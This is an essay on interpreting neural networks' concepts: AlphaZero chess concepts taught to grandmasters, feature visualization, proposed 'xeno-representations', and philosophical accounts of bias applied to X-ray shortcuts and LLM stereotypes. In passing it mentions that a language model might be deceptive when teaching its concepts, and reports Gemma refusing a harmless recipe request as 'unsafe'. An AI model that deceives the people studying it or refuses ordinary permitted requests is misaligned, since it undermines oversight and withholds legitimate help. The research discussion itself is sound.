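The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 units, but suppose a layer has only three. After one move, their activity is (2, 5, 1) in the preferred sequence and (2, 1, 4) in the rejected one. After the next move, it is (3, 6, 1) and (3, 2, 0). The list of weights (0, 1, 0) gives the preferred sequence the higher score after both moves, 5 to 1 and then 6 to 2, so the second unit alone separates the sequences. The list (0, 0, 1) fails because it gives the preferred sequence the lower score after the first move, 1 to 4.

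This procedure produces many lists, most of which represent useless concepts or ones players already know. To find concepts AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of it disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of the network that rarely chose AlphaZero's move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Finally, they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its list more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than on grandmasters' games. That removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

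The last filter measures novelty indirectly, because it compares the games that people and AlphaZero have played. A player may understand an idea but seldom reach a position where it applies.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

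| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes one of the failures, which involved the concept of gaining space instead of winning back lost material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before any teaching, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle because the opponent seemed able to keep an extra pawn.

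The overall gain is large, but it may not come entirely from learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. With the student network, they controlled for general learning by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have been the equivalent control for people, but finding eight players of this strength would be hard.

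AlphaZero's preferences can also be accidents of training rather than discoveries about chess. In one well-known opening, many experts consider two replies equally good. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two strongly preferred the alternative. A concept taken from a single network could reflect a similar accident, although it would still be useful if it helped players find stronger moves.

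### How foreign the chess concepts are

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square that the grandmaster would have chosen immediately. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker, so White can later sacrifice the queen and still have the better position, even though the detour seems to waste a move. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn advance in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas and called the second "not natural". He later solved two of the four new puzzles for this concept.

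Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using an opponent's tactical weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes. They admit that this description may be incomplete and that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Players already knew each element, including provoking a pawn and sacrificing a queen. The new part was how and when AlphaZero combined them. This fits the paper's definition of superhuman knowledge, which includes new ways of reasoning with existing human knowledge, but it is weaker evidence for concepts wholly unlike ours. The study does show that people can begin to learn a machine's concept from examples before anyone can define it.

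Some networks learn from signals that people neither produce nor understand. Pierucci and colleagues cite Dolph2Vec, a network trained on dolphin recordings. It recovered the categories of signature whistles, the calls that identify individual dolphins, as well as finer structure in the sounds. Biologists already knew about signature whistles, so that match is a reason to trust the network. They can't check the finer structure in the same way, and it might matter to dolphins or might only reflect differences between recordings.

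### Why a search tends to find familiar concepts

A probe can only find what its labels describe, and methods that compare each unit with a fixed vocabulary of objects and textures have the same limitation.

Suppose a network uses 1,000 features, of which 200 correspond to human concepts. A team that tests for 100 of those concepts and finds 90 would get the same result with or without the other 800 features, which nobody tested for. The result therefore doesn't show that the network thinks much as people do. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the puzzle, attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why we see no sign of aliens in so large a universe. Networks could organize information in a vast number of ways, yet studies keep finding concepts we know, perhaps because researchers look for those.

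Methods that work without labels, such as sparse autoencoders, avoid part of the problem. But researchers often judge the components these methods find by whether people can name them, which reintroduces labels. Simon and Zou, for example, scored the protein network's components against a catalogue.

Researchers have good reason to prefer components that people can name, because the others may be artifacts of the method. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which components matched recognizable properties of the input but had little effect on the network's output, and in which the results depended heavily on how researchers trained the autoencoder. Even a component with a clear name can be irrelevant to what the network does, so an unnamed one needs some other evidence in its favour.

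Names can also mislead. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Its discoverers called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think the familiar word "sentiment" encourages people to overlook systematic differences between what the unit tracks and what people mean by the word.

### Pictures of what a unit responds to

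Feature visualization tries to show, without using labels, what a unit in a vision network responds to. It starts with an image of random noise, measures the unit's response, and changes the pixels slightly to increase that response. After many repetitions, the image produces a very strong response, but it usually still looks like noise to people, much like the faint patterns that can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon.

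To get recognizable pictures, researchers add a preference for smoother images. They may blur or shift the image between steps, or they may subtract a penalty from the unit's response:

score = response − λ × roughness

Here λ sets how much smoothness counts. The edge filter from the earlier example of pixel rows shows what this does. Suppose a unit adds up all the filter's outputs after the threshold, and measure roughness by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

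| Row of pixels | Response | Roughness | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 9 0 9 0 9 0 | 27 | 54 | 27 | −5.4 |
| 0 0 0 9 9 9 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3.6 |

Adding the penalty changes the top-scoring row from the striped one to the one with a single clean edge, and an observer would probably conclude that the unit detects a single edge. But the unit has not changed, and it still responds three times as strongly to the stripes as to the edge. The clearer picture reflects the researcher's preference for smooth images more than what the unit responds to most.

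In critical studies of machine vision, "perceptual bias" means the difference between how people reasonably expect a vision system to represent the visual world and how it actually does. Collecting more varied photographs cannot fully remove perceptual bias in this sense, because part of it comes from the network's inductive biases. Making visualizations of the network easier to read can hide the difference, because a recognizable dog leads viewers to think that the network represents dogs as people see them.

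Smoothed visualizations are still useful for learning about the training data. If the picture for the class "dumbbell" always includes an arm, for instance, the training photographs probably did too. But smoothed visualizations are a poor way to look for concepts that people lack, because smoothing favours images that people can recognize.

### The proposal to search for xeno-representations

Pierucci and colleagues call everything that a model represents and uses M, and the part that people can adequately relate to their own concepts H. They call the rest of M xeno-representations. This term is narrower than "alien" often is in discussions of AI. A system can be far more capable than people, have goals that people dislike, or produce ideas that no person would have thought of, and still use only distinctions that people can grasp once someone points them out. AlphaZero's bishop move is an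 unexpected idea of this sort.

A counting argument shows that H need not cover everything. A property of a network's internal state is a way of dividing its possible states into those that have the property and those that don't. If the network can be in infinitely many states, a theorem of Georg Cantor implies that there are more such divisions than finite descriptions, even counting descriptions in mathematics or computer code. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

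Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states. One could then describe any property by listing the states that have it, but the list would usually be far too long to use. A network of ten units that are each either on or off has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are only about 10¹⁴⁸ descriptions of up to 100 characters, so almost none of the properties has a description that short.

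The count proves very little about what networks learn, because ten light switches also have 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ properties, and light switches have no concepts. Almost all of these properties are arbitrary groupings of states, like most of the groups that Watanabe counted in the ugly duckling theorem. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and reserve the word "representation" for a distinction that tracks some regularity and affects the network's computation. They say that only experiments can show whether any representations lie outside H.

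Another problem with the argument is that it counts finite descriptions, and a component can have a finite description without matching a human concept. A finite program with finitely many weights computes every component in a real network, so "the states in which component 512 exceeds 3" is a short and exact description, given the program. We may still learn nothing from it about what the component means. If xeno-representations exist, many of them will probably be easy to specify in this way but hard to understand.

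### How to test for one

Pierucci and colleagues propose three conditions for a candidate. Researchers must be able to find the same internal structure repeatedly in different contexts. Changing it must change what the model does. And attempts to say what it means must remain weak or inconsistent even though the structure itself is stable. They write the second condition as

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

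Here Z is the candidate's activity, and "do" means that the researchers set that activity themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. Y is some measurable result, which need not be meaningful. It could be how often the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a".

Almost any large change to a network's activity will affect its output, so the test needs controls. Researchers should compare the change with equally large changes in random directions and check that the model is still coherent. They should also choose the candidate and the expected effect before testing them on new data, because a search through thousands of components and outcomes will find some striking pairs by chance.

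These are sensible tests for whether a structure is important in the model. The third condition is weaker, because people may fail to name a component for several reasons. It could be a mixture of familiar features. If one direction in a language model stands for foxes and another for jealousy, a direction halfway between them will be easy to find again and will reliably affect the text, but people will probably disagree about what it means. Checking that several independent methods find the same structure, as the paper proposes, would help to exclude such cases. People could also have given up too early or lacked the right training. Human concepts also change over time, as Freiesleben's example of "smartphone" shows, so a concept outside H in 2026 may enter it later.

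The proposal does not yet describe an actual xeno-representation, only hypothetical ones, such as a single feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a false ending in a piece of music and an exception that changes the meaning of a law. The phrase "something that overturns an expectation" covers all three fairly well. Pierucci and colleagues reply that the model might use a more exact distinction that this phrase only approximates. That is possible, but to show it they would need cases that fit the phrase but don't activate the feature. Such cases would also help people understand the distinction.

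### Whether an untranslatable concept makes sense

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that the idea of a completely untranslatable set of concepts is incoherent. Our evidence that a stranger's sounds are a language is that we can interpret them, so if we could translate none of them, we would have no reason to think they expressed concepts. We translate by assuming that the stranger agrees with us about most things, and once we can translate most of the sounds, we can treat the remaining puzzles as differences of opinion or of meaning.

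In Davidson's example, a companion sees a ketch sail by and calls it a yawl. The two kinds of boat are similar but differ in the position of the smaller mast. The companion may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use the word "yawl" differently from us. We choose whichever interpretation makes better sense of everything else the companion says and does.

Applied to a network, the argument is that we have no reason to speak of a concept when nobody can interpret the component. Pierucci and colleagues reply with the good point that researchers can locate and alter a representation before they understand it. Davidson's interpreter could only observe what speakers said and did, whereas researchers can open the network and measure whether a structure recurs and what it affects. This gives them evidence that the structure is more than noise without translating it.

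That reply leaves open whether the structure is a concept. A mechanic can find a gear in a clock, remove it and predict the result, but the gear is not a concept of anything. Pierucci and colleagues add that a representation must track some regularity. To show that a structure does this, researchers have to find out which inputs activate it and which similar ones don't, and by then they have started to interpret it. A structure that people could not interpret even in part would therefore be hard to tell apart from one that represents nothing.

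Davidson's argument concerns concepts that are untranslatable in principle, so it leaves room for concepts that people grasp only partly and is compatible with people learning new ones. The grandmasters seem to have partly grasped AlphaZero's concept. They could apply it in some new positions, though neither they nor the researchers could define it.

Fazi, who described deep learning as free of human modes of representation, makes the broader claim that a network's abstractions and human ones are "incommensurable". The term comes from the philosophy of science, where Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend used it for rival theories that lack a common measure. On Fazi's view, a network is hard to explain partly because its calculations are long or hidden, but also because an explanation has to translate the network's abstractions into a different form, one suited to human minds.

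Davidson's objection to such claims was that we can describe a difference between two points of view only if we can place both in a common framework. Kuhn's defence was that incommensurable things can still be compared. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, but we can see that the diagonal is longer. Similarly, we could describe how a network's categories differ from ours without being able to translate them exactly.

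AlphaZero is evidence against the strongest version of Fazi's claim, that machine and human abstraction have nothing in common. Probes could read many human chess concepts from the network, even though it had never seen a human game. A milder version, that translation between the two often loses something, fits the evidence better. For example, GraphCast's component for tropical cyclones overlapped only partly with the storm maps that people had made.

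Researchers can estimate how much information is lost when a network's activity is put into words. Pierucci and colleagues describe a method that turns the activity into an ordinary sentence and then tries to reconstruct the activity from that sentence alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the sentence preserved. A poor reconstruction would not prove that the missing information can't be put into words, because the system that writes the sentences may be bad at it.

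### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues suggest coining words for machine concepts, much as people do for their own new ideas. They argue that a short word is easier to use and to combine with others than a long description in existing words, even if the description can express the same thing. Without "house", for example, we would have to explain the idea every time, and we would have no simple way to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". A good word also has to be general enough to use often, unlike a complete list of a network's weights, and specific enough to be informative, unlike "thing".

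Hewitt and colleagues added one new word to Gemma, a language model from Google, and adjusted only the list of numbers that stands for that word. They wanted the word to mean "good by Gemma's standards", so they had Gemma write several answers to each of a set of requests and score them. They then trained the word so that using it to ask for a good answer made Gemma's highest-scoring answers more likely and its lowest-scoring ones less likely.

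The new word worked in combinations that were not in its training. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. The refusal reflects Gemma's own standards, since the answers it scored lowest were often refusals. But the effect was modest. Over 50 attempts at each, Gemma scored the "good" answers 3.8 out of 5 on average and the "not good" ones 3.2.

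The experiment also began with a human category. The researchers looked for Gemma's standard of a good answer and found where it differed from what they expected. This method is useful for correcting a familiar concept, but it would not reveal a distinction that nobody had thought to ask about.

People can use a new word to call up a machine's concept without understanding the concept. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a word trained to make a later version of Gemma answer in a single sentence. When the researchers asked the model for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". The paper calls such a word a machine-only synonym, meaning one that is relevant to the model's behaviour but unintuitive to people. Someone could explain "lack" afterwards by saying that short answers lack detail, but few people would have predicted the word. Such explanations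 are easy to invent, which is a reason to test them on new cases before believing them.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models could teach people their concepts in conversation. Its example is a hypothetical chess model that introduces a new word for one of its ideas, works out what a player already understands, and chooses puzzles to match. Learners could ask the model why their own moves were worse, which the grandmasters could not do. The method would depend on the model's cooperation, and the paper recommends inspecting the network directly where a model might be deceptive. It works best for concepts slightly beyond what the learner can manage alone, so it suits AlphaZero's chess ideas better than anything as remote as a xeno-representation.

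## What "bias" means, and when a difference from human concepts is one

"Bias" has several technical meanings, and whether a difference from human concepts counts as a bias can depend on which meaning is used. Few people would call AlphaZero's bishop move biased, even though a grandmaster would not have played it, because it helps to win games. But when researchers found that image classifiers relied on texture more than people do, they called that a bias.

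### Statistical bias

In statistics, an estimator is a rule for working out an unknown quantity from a sample. Its bias is the gap between what it gives on average and the truth:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

E stands for the average over all the samples one might have drawn. Suppose a bag holds three tickets numbered 1, 2 and 3, and someone who draws one ticket has to estimate the highest number in the bag. The table compares two rules:

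| Ticket drawn | Rule A: give the number drawn | Rule B: double it and subtract 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Average estimate | 2 | 3 |
| Bias | −1 | 0 |
| Average squared error | 1.67 | 2.67 |

Rule B is unbiased, but its errors are larger. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures how much the estimates scatter around their own average. Rule A has some bias but little scatter, so a statistician might well prefer it. Bias in this sense is not always a fault. It is an average error over samples, so a single wrong answer can't reveal it.

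The formula needs a true value. A cyclone's position has one, and so does the sex in a patient's records, but there is none for whether the unbaked bagel, which could also count as dough, is a bagel. We could replace the missing value with something measurable, such as the share of people who would call the object a bagel. If that share is 40 per cent, and networks trained on different samples estimate it at 55 per cent on average, their bias is 15 percentage points. But this is an error about people's opinions, and someone has to decide whether opinions are the right target, because the formula doesn't determine that.

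Even when there is a true value to compare against, averaging can hide errors. A network that guesses men's ages five years too high and women's five years too low has no overall bias when tested on equal numbers of each. The bias only appears when we average the errors for men and women separately.

### Bias as whatever settles an open question

A circle on a flat page looks like a bump if it is lighter at the top and like a dent if it is lighter at the bottom. The light from the first circle fits a bump lit from above, a dent lit from below, or a flat page with printed shading. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) explains that the visual system chooses among these by assuming that light comes from above. This assumption usually gives the right answer outdoors, because the sun is overhead, but it gives the wrong one here because the circles are flat. A deep-sea animal that lived with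 light from below would do better with the opposite assumption.

Such an assumption is a bias on the functional account, which the philosophers Gabbrielle Johnson and Louise Antony defend. On this account, a bias is anything that guides a learner to one conclusion when the evidence allows several. Johnson sums this up as "bias exists anywhere induction does". The account extends Mitchell's idea of inductive bias from learning machines to people, their senses and their institutions.

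The account also covers prejudice. In Johnson's example, Mary applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. One evaluator believes that women are bad at abstract thought. Another sincerely supports equality but feels, for reasons that would not survive questioning, that Mary is unsuitable. The third is a computer program that compares applicants with past successes, most of whom were men. All three go from "woman" to "unsuitable", so they have the same bias, although they have little else in common. We can therefore compare a program with a person without assuming that the program has beliefs. A fourth evaluator looks only at test scores and never learns Mary's sex. Johnson argues that even this evaluator may have a gender bias if women score lower because they have had less access to preparation.

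Every learner needs biases, so something else must distinguish good ones from bad ones. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, argues that whether a bias is good or bad depends on the environment, not on where the bias came from. A bent coin is harmless in a magic show, but betting with one against people who think it is fair is cheating. People tend to assume that members of a group share a hidden nature. This assumption often helps them learn about the world efficiently, but in an unjust society it produces false beliefs about religions and races.

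Both a network's concept of a dog and a child's involve a bias on this account, so we can't use the label to decide which of them is at fault. Thomas Kelly, the main defender of the rival account, also objects in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that in many typical cases of bias, the evidence doesn't leave the question open. A judge who convicts someone against overwhelming evidence, for example, ignores the evidence rather than filling a gap in it. Johnson concedes that confirmation bias looks like an odd way to choose between equally supported answers, and suggests that it may have evolved from abilities that did serve this purpose. That is possible, but the account then depends on an evolutionary history that is hard to establish.

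### Bias as a departure from a norm

Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, argues that bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, meaning a standard against which a judgment counts as right or wrong. A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a criminal court, which ought to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The court is biased if it fails because the judge presumes that defendants of one race are guilty, but not if it sometimes fails because of faulty evidence and its mistakes follow no pattern.

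The relevant norm can depend on a person's role. The same review gives the example of a woman at a swimming pool who can save only one of two drowning children, her own daughter or a stranger's son. As a parent she may favour her daughter, and most people would be appalled if she didn't. But a lifeguard on duty ought to be impartial, so acting on the same preference would depart from a norm.

Kelly's account also explains why accusations of bias often provoke counter-accusations. If two people disagree about which norm is genuine, each will see the other as departing from the genuine one.

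The main difficulty is that some systematic departures don't look like biases. Johnson gives the example of someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". A critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the example of a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule. When a defender steps sideways into the path of a player with the ball, the defender has committed the foul, but this referee always calls it on the player with the ball. The referee makes this mistake equally often for both teams. The reviewer concludes that the referee is incompetent but not biased, although the referee departs from the rules systematically.

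Kelly replies that the account is an explication. This is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a messy everyday concept with a more exact one that serves theory better, even if it departs from ordinary usage in marginal cases. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the departure is not marginal, since the account would count anyone who repeatedly commits the same logical fallacy as biased.

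Kelly also points out that typical biases break a rule of symmetry, which is to treat like cases alike. This helps explain why "girdle" isn't a typical bias, since mispronouncing a name doesn't favour anyone. It may also explain why people could disagree about the referee, who treats the two teams alike but attackers worse than defenders. A fan might reasonably complain of a bias towards the defence. Whether we see a bias seems to depend on which groups we compare, as it did with the network that guessed people's ages.

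Some biases, such as the assumption that light comes from above, don't seem to break any genuine norm. Kelly therefore distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias", which implies criticism, from a non-pejorative one. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time departs from the standard set by a fair coin, but calling it biased doesn't criticise it. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that this distinction fails to protect Kelly's account from counterexamples, and doubts that the word has a non-pejorative sense. Replying in *In Defense of Bias*, Kelly resists the suggestion that every neutral use of the word is a misuse.

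Statisticians and computer scientists routinely use the word "bias" neutrally, and it is hard to dismiss that use as a mistake. Someone who agrees with Berker could answer that the technical terms are separate words, like "bank" in "river bank" and "savings bank". Either way, a phrase such as "texture bias" in AI research may refer only to a preference, and it takes a further argument to show that the preference is a fault.

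Philosophers disagree about whether misleading evidence can make someone biased. People once believed, on the evidence they had, that the sun goes round the earth. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that following misleading evidence is not bias, because the norm for belief is to fit the evidence. Kelly disagrees, arguing in the talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias* that a person's social environment can make them biased even if their thinking works impeccably. The dispute matters for trained networks because a network can be in the same position when its training works as intended but its data are misleading.

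### One learned concept under four norms

Networks that read X-rays are a well-studied example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent from the other. The X-rays also differed in ways that had nothing to do with lungs, such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. A network trained to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

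The researchers scored the pneumonia network by how often it rated a picture with pneumonia above one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.93 on new pictures from the same two hospital systems but only 0.82 on pictures from a third. A rule that used only the hospital system would have scored 0.86 on pictures from the first two.

These scores suggest that the network used the hospital as a cue, but the third system's pictures might have been harder. Zech and colleagues therefore varied how common pneumonia was in the training pictures from the other two systems. When it was equally common in both, the network did about as well on the third system's pictures as on the rest. When it was ten times as common in one as in the other, scores rose for those two systems, without a matching gain for the third.

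The network has learned roughly the concept "looks like a picture from the hospital with many pneumonia cases". On the functional account, this involves a bias because the network behaves as if the connection between hospital and disease holds elsewhere, though the training pictures don't show whether it does. On Kelly's account, whether it is a bias depends on the norm.

If the norm is agreement with people, the network departs from it, because radiologists diagnose pneumonia from the lungs rather than the metal markers. The departure is smaller than it seems, though, because doctors also consider how common a disease is among their patients.

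If the norm is predictive accuracy, a model is right to use the hospital as evidence as long as the pictures come from the same two systems. Suppose a shadow on the lung multiplies the odds of pneumonia by ten. Where 34 per cent of pictures show the disease, the shadow raises the probability to about 84 per cent, but where 1.2 per cent do, it raises it to only about 11 per cent. The best prediction for two identical pairs of lungs therefore depends on the hospital. In a third hospital, the markers no longer indicate how common the disease is, so relying on them produces errors.

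Judging the concept by its fitness for a purpose can give yet another answer. A doctor who wants to know what the lungs show, and who already knows how common pneumonia is locally, would count the hospital twice by relying on this network, because its output already reflects where the X-ray was taken. The same concept would suit someone sorting misfiled X-rays by hospital.

Fairness concerns who bears the errors. The network gives a pneumonia patient at the hospital with few cases a lower score than a patient whose lungs are in the same condition at the other hospital, so it is more likely to miss the first patient's disease. If the two hospitals serve different social groups, the hospital becomes a stand-in for the group, as test scores did in Mary's case. But treating patients differently is not always unfair. Doctors are right to consider a patient's sex when estimating breast cancer risk.

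The problem goes beyond pneumonia and hospital markers. For *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Brandon Hill and colleagues trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The networks scored 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer on the same scale. A knee X-ray doesn't show what a person eats or drinks, so the networks must have used information correlated with diet, such as the patient's background or the clinic that took the picture. Predicting a label accurately is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the medical concept the label stands for.

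*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), by Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues, found that disease classifiers used demographic information as a shortcut. Correcting for this made the classifiers fairer on data like their training data, but the improvement often did not carry over to new hospitals. The classifiers that were fairest there were often those whose internal activity contained less demographic information. A developer who checks for fairness at only one hospital may therefore miss a bias that affects patients at another.

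### Resemblance to people and correctness

Whether a concept resembles a human one and whether it meets a norm are separate questions, so there are four combinations:

| | Meets the norm | Departs from the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | AlphaZero's values for the pieces, close to those beginners learn (norm: predicting who wins) | Stereotypes learned from human text (norm: fairness) |
| Not human-like | AlphaZero's bishop detour (norm: winning) | Hospital markers as a sign of pneumonia (norm: accuracy at a new hospital) |

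On the functional account, all four concepts involve biases. On Kelly's account, only the two on the right are biased, provided they depart from the norm systematically. Changing the norm can move a concept between columns but not between rows, because it doesn't affect how much the concept resembles a human one. For example, the hospital markers would be on the left if the norm were accuracy at the original hospitals.

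### Stereotypes learned from text

Stereotypes are the clearest case of a system being faulty because it resembles people. The classic evidence comes from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), by Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan. They used word vectors computed from a vast collection of web pages. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes for a word from the words around it, so that words with similar uses lie close together. The researchers then measured whether one group of words lay closer to pleasant words than another group did.

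The test of word vectors was modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, which psychologists take as a sign that people associate flowers with pleasantness. The word vectors had the same association. They also placed typically white American names closer to pleasant words than typically Black ones, and women's names closer to words about family than to words about careers. How strongly the vectors linked an occupation with women correlated at about 0.9 with the actual share of women in it.

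So the same procedure produced a harmless association, an unfair one and an accurate one. This fits Antony's view that the origin of a bias doesn't determine whether it is good.

Modern chatbots seldom express stereotypes openly, because developers train them not to. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, a study that appeared in *PNAS* in 2025, looked for them indirectly. On one standard test, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked enough information in 98 per cent of the questions designed to tempt it into a stereotype. The researchers then gave it lists of words and asked it to write one of two other words, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. They scored the result as follows:

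score = (share of the "girl" words that fit the stereotype) + (share of the "boy" words that fit it) − 1

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. In one typical answer about 14 school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" after five sciences and two humanities, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another answer, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives a score of 1. Bai and colleagues note that people also have this association, but in a less extreme form, so the model had picked up a human stereotype and exaggerated it.

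Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found stereotypical associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested. These associations alone do not prove that a model treats anyone unfairly, since the task requires a choice and writing "girl" after "literature" harms nobody. The researchers therefore also tested decisions, by having GPT-4 write profiles of a Black and a white job candidate and then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the white candidate as the executive. The decisions were less biased than the associations on average and concerned invented people, but they are much closer to unjust treatment in practice.

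Later models can give different answers when they reason before responding. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the word test to models released in 2024 and 2025, using the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent effects in the original study. The table gives the average scores:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
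|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT figures compare two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The Claude figures come from one model with reasoning turned off and on. The learned association was presumably present in both conditions, and reasoning changed whether it affected the answer.

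Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause", which is neutral in meaning but usually appears with bad things, such as damage or illness. Reasoning did not reduce these associations. Reasoning therefore seems to suppress only socially sensitive associations, perhaps because developers had trained the models to avoid stereotypes.

It is less obvious which norm the stereotypes violate. A language model is trained to predict text, and the text contains the stereotypes, so learning them helps the model do its task and doesn't violate a norm of fitting the evidence. Some of the associations are also true of the world. Antony discusses the claim that most women value family over career, which may be statistically accurate. But when the claim is used to explain why elite universities have few women scientists, it suggests that women are simply like that, and draws attention away from the conditions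 that force women but not men to choose between them.

Whether a program should use an association again depends on its purpose. A program that estimates how many nurses are women should use the association between nursing and women, but one that recommends careers to individual girls should not, even if the association would help predict what they end up doing. In such cases, following one norm may require departing from another. Public Discourse describes a referee who learns that terrorists will murder his family unless he fixes a game. Morality requires him to make biased calls, but they are still biased relative to the rules of basketball. Similarly, a career program that ignores accurate statistics for the sake of fairness departs systematically from the norm of accuracy, but this may be justified.

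### Whether difference alone can be a bias

If a network's categories differ from ours, ours differ from the network's by the same amount. If difference alone were enough for bias, the grandmasters would be as biased as AlphaZero. To say that only one side is biased, we need a norm, which is a reason to treat the other side as the standard.

Researchers sometimes define bias as a difference, but such a definition can still depend on a norm. "Perceptual bias", for example, is a gap between how a vision system works and what people reasonably expect of it. The word "reasonably" implies that a system should work as its users are entitled to expect. That norm is plausible for a medical program that doctors rely on without being able to check every answer, but it has little force for a chess program whose owners hope it will surprise them.

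A stronger defence is that a difference is evidence of bias, even if it isn't itself a bias. People have a lot of experience with dogs, shoes and lungs, so a program that disagrees with them about these has often made a mistake. How often depends on the subject and on how good the people's answers are. When Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed a strong classifier's disagreements with ImageNet's labels, only a little over half turned out to be real mistakes, so a disagreement was a good reason to check the picture again but not enough to establish a mistake.

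Disagreement with people is weakest as evidence of a machine's error where the machine is most useful. Ophthalmologists can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, so their disagreement with a network that does better than chance is almost no evidence that the network is wrong. Agreement can also mislead, because someone who checked a language model only for resemblance to people would count its stereotypes as a success.

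### When people's agreement is the right norm

Human agreement is the right standard when people's judgments determine the answer, as with whether dough is already a bagel or whether a remark is polite. A network that systematically disagrees with competent speakers on such questions is wrong, because no further fact could make it right. It still matters which people set the standard, since a remark that is polite in one place can be rude in another, and a network trained on the average answer might fit neither place.

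Agreement with people is also the right norm when the purpose is to predict or imitate them. Peterson and colleagues wanted a network that made human mistakes, so one that sorted their blurry animal images perfectly would have been worse.

In other cases, agreement matters only because it serves some further goal. Freiesleben, for example, argues that people could better understand self-driving cars that use human features. But if a car recognized pedestrians more reliably by a cue that people don't use, easier understanding would have to be weighed against the lives saved. Similarly, if people's answers are the standard only because they are the best evidence available, they stop being the standard once better evidence is available. Radiologists' readings may be a sensible standard for a network until laboratory tests show who had pneumonia. If the network then agrees with the tests rather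 than the radiologists, it is right.

The hardest cases are categories that people's judgments create and that also affect how people are treated, such as "looks professional". The phrase has no meaning apart from how people judge clothes, hair and manner, so a network would have to match those judgments to apply it correctly. If people think some ethnic groups' hairstyles look less professional, the network would learn that too. An employer who used the network to choose staff could not defend the result by saying it matched what people think, because the judgments that define the phrase are not necessarily a fair way to decide who gets a job.

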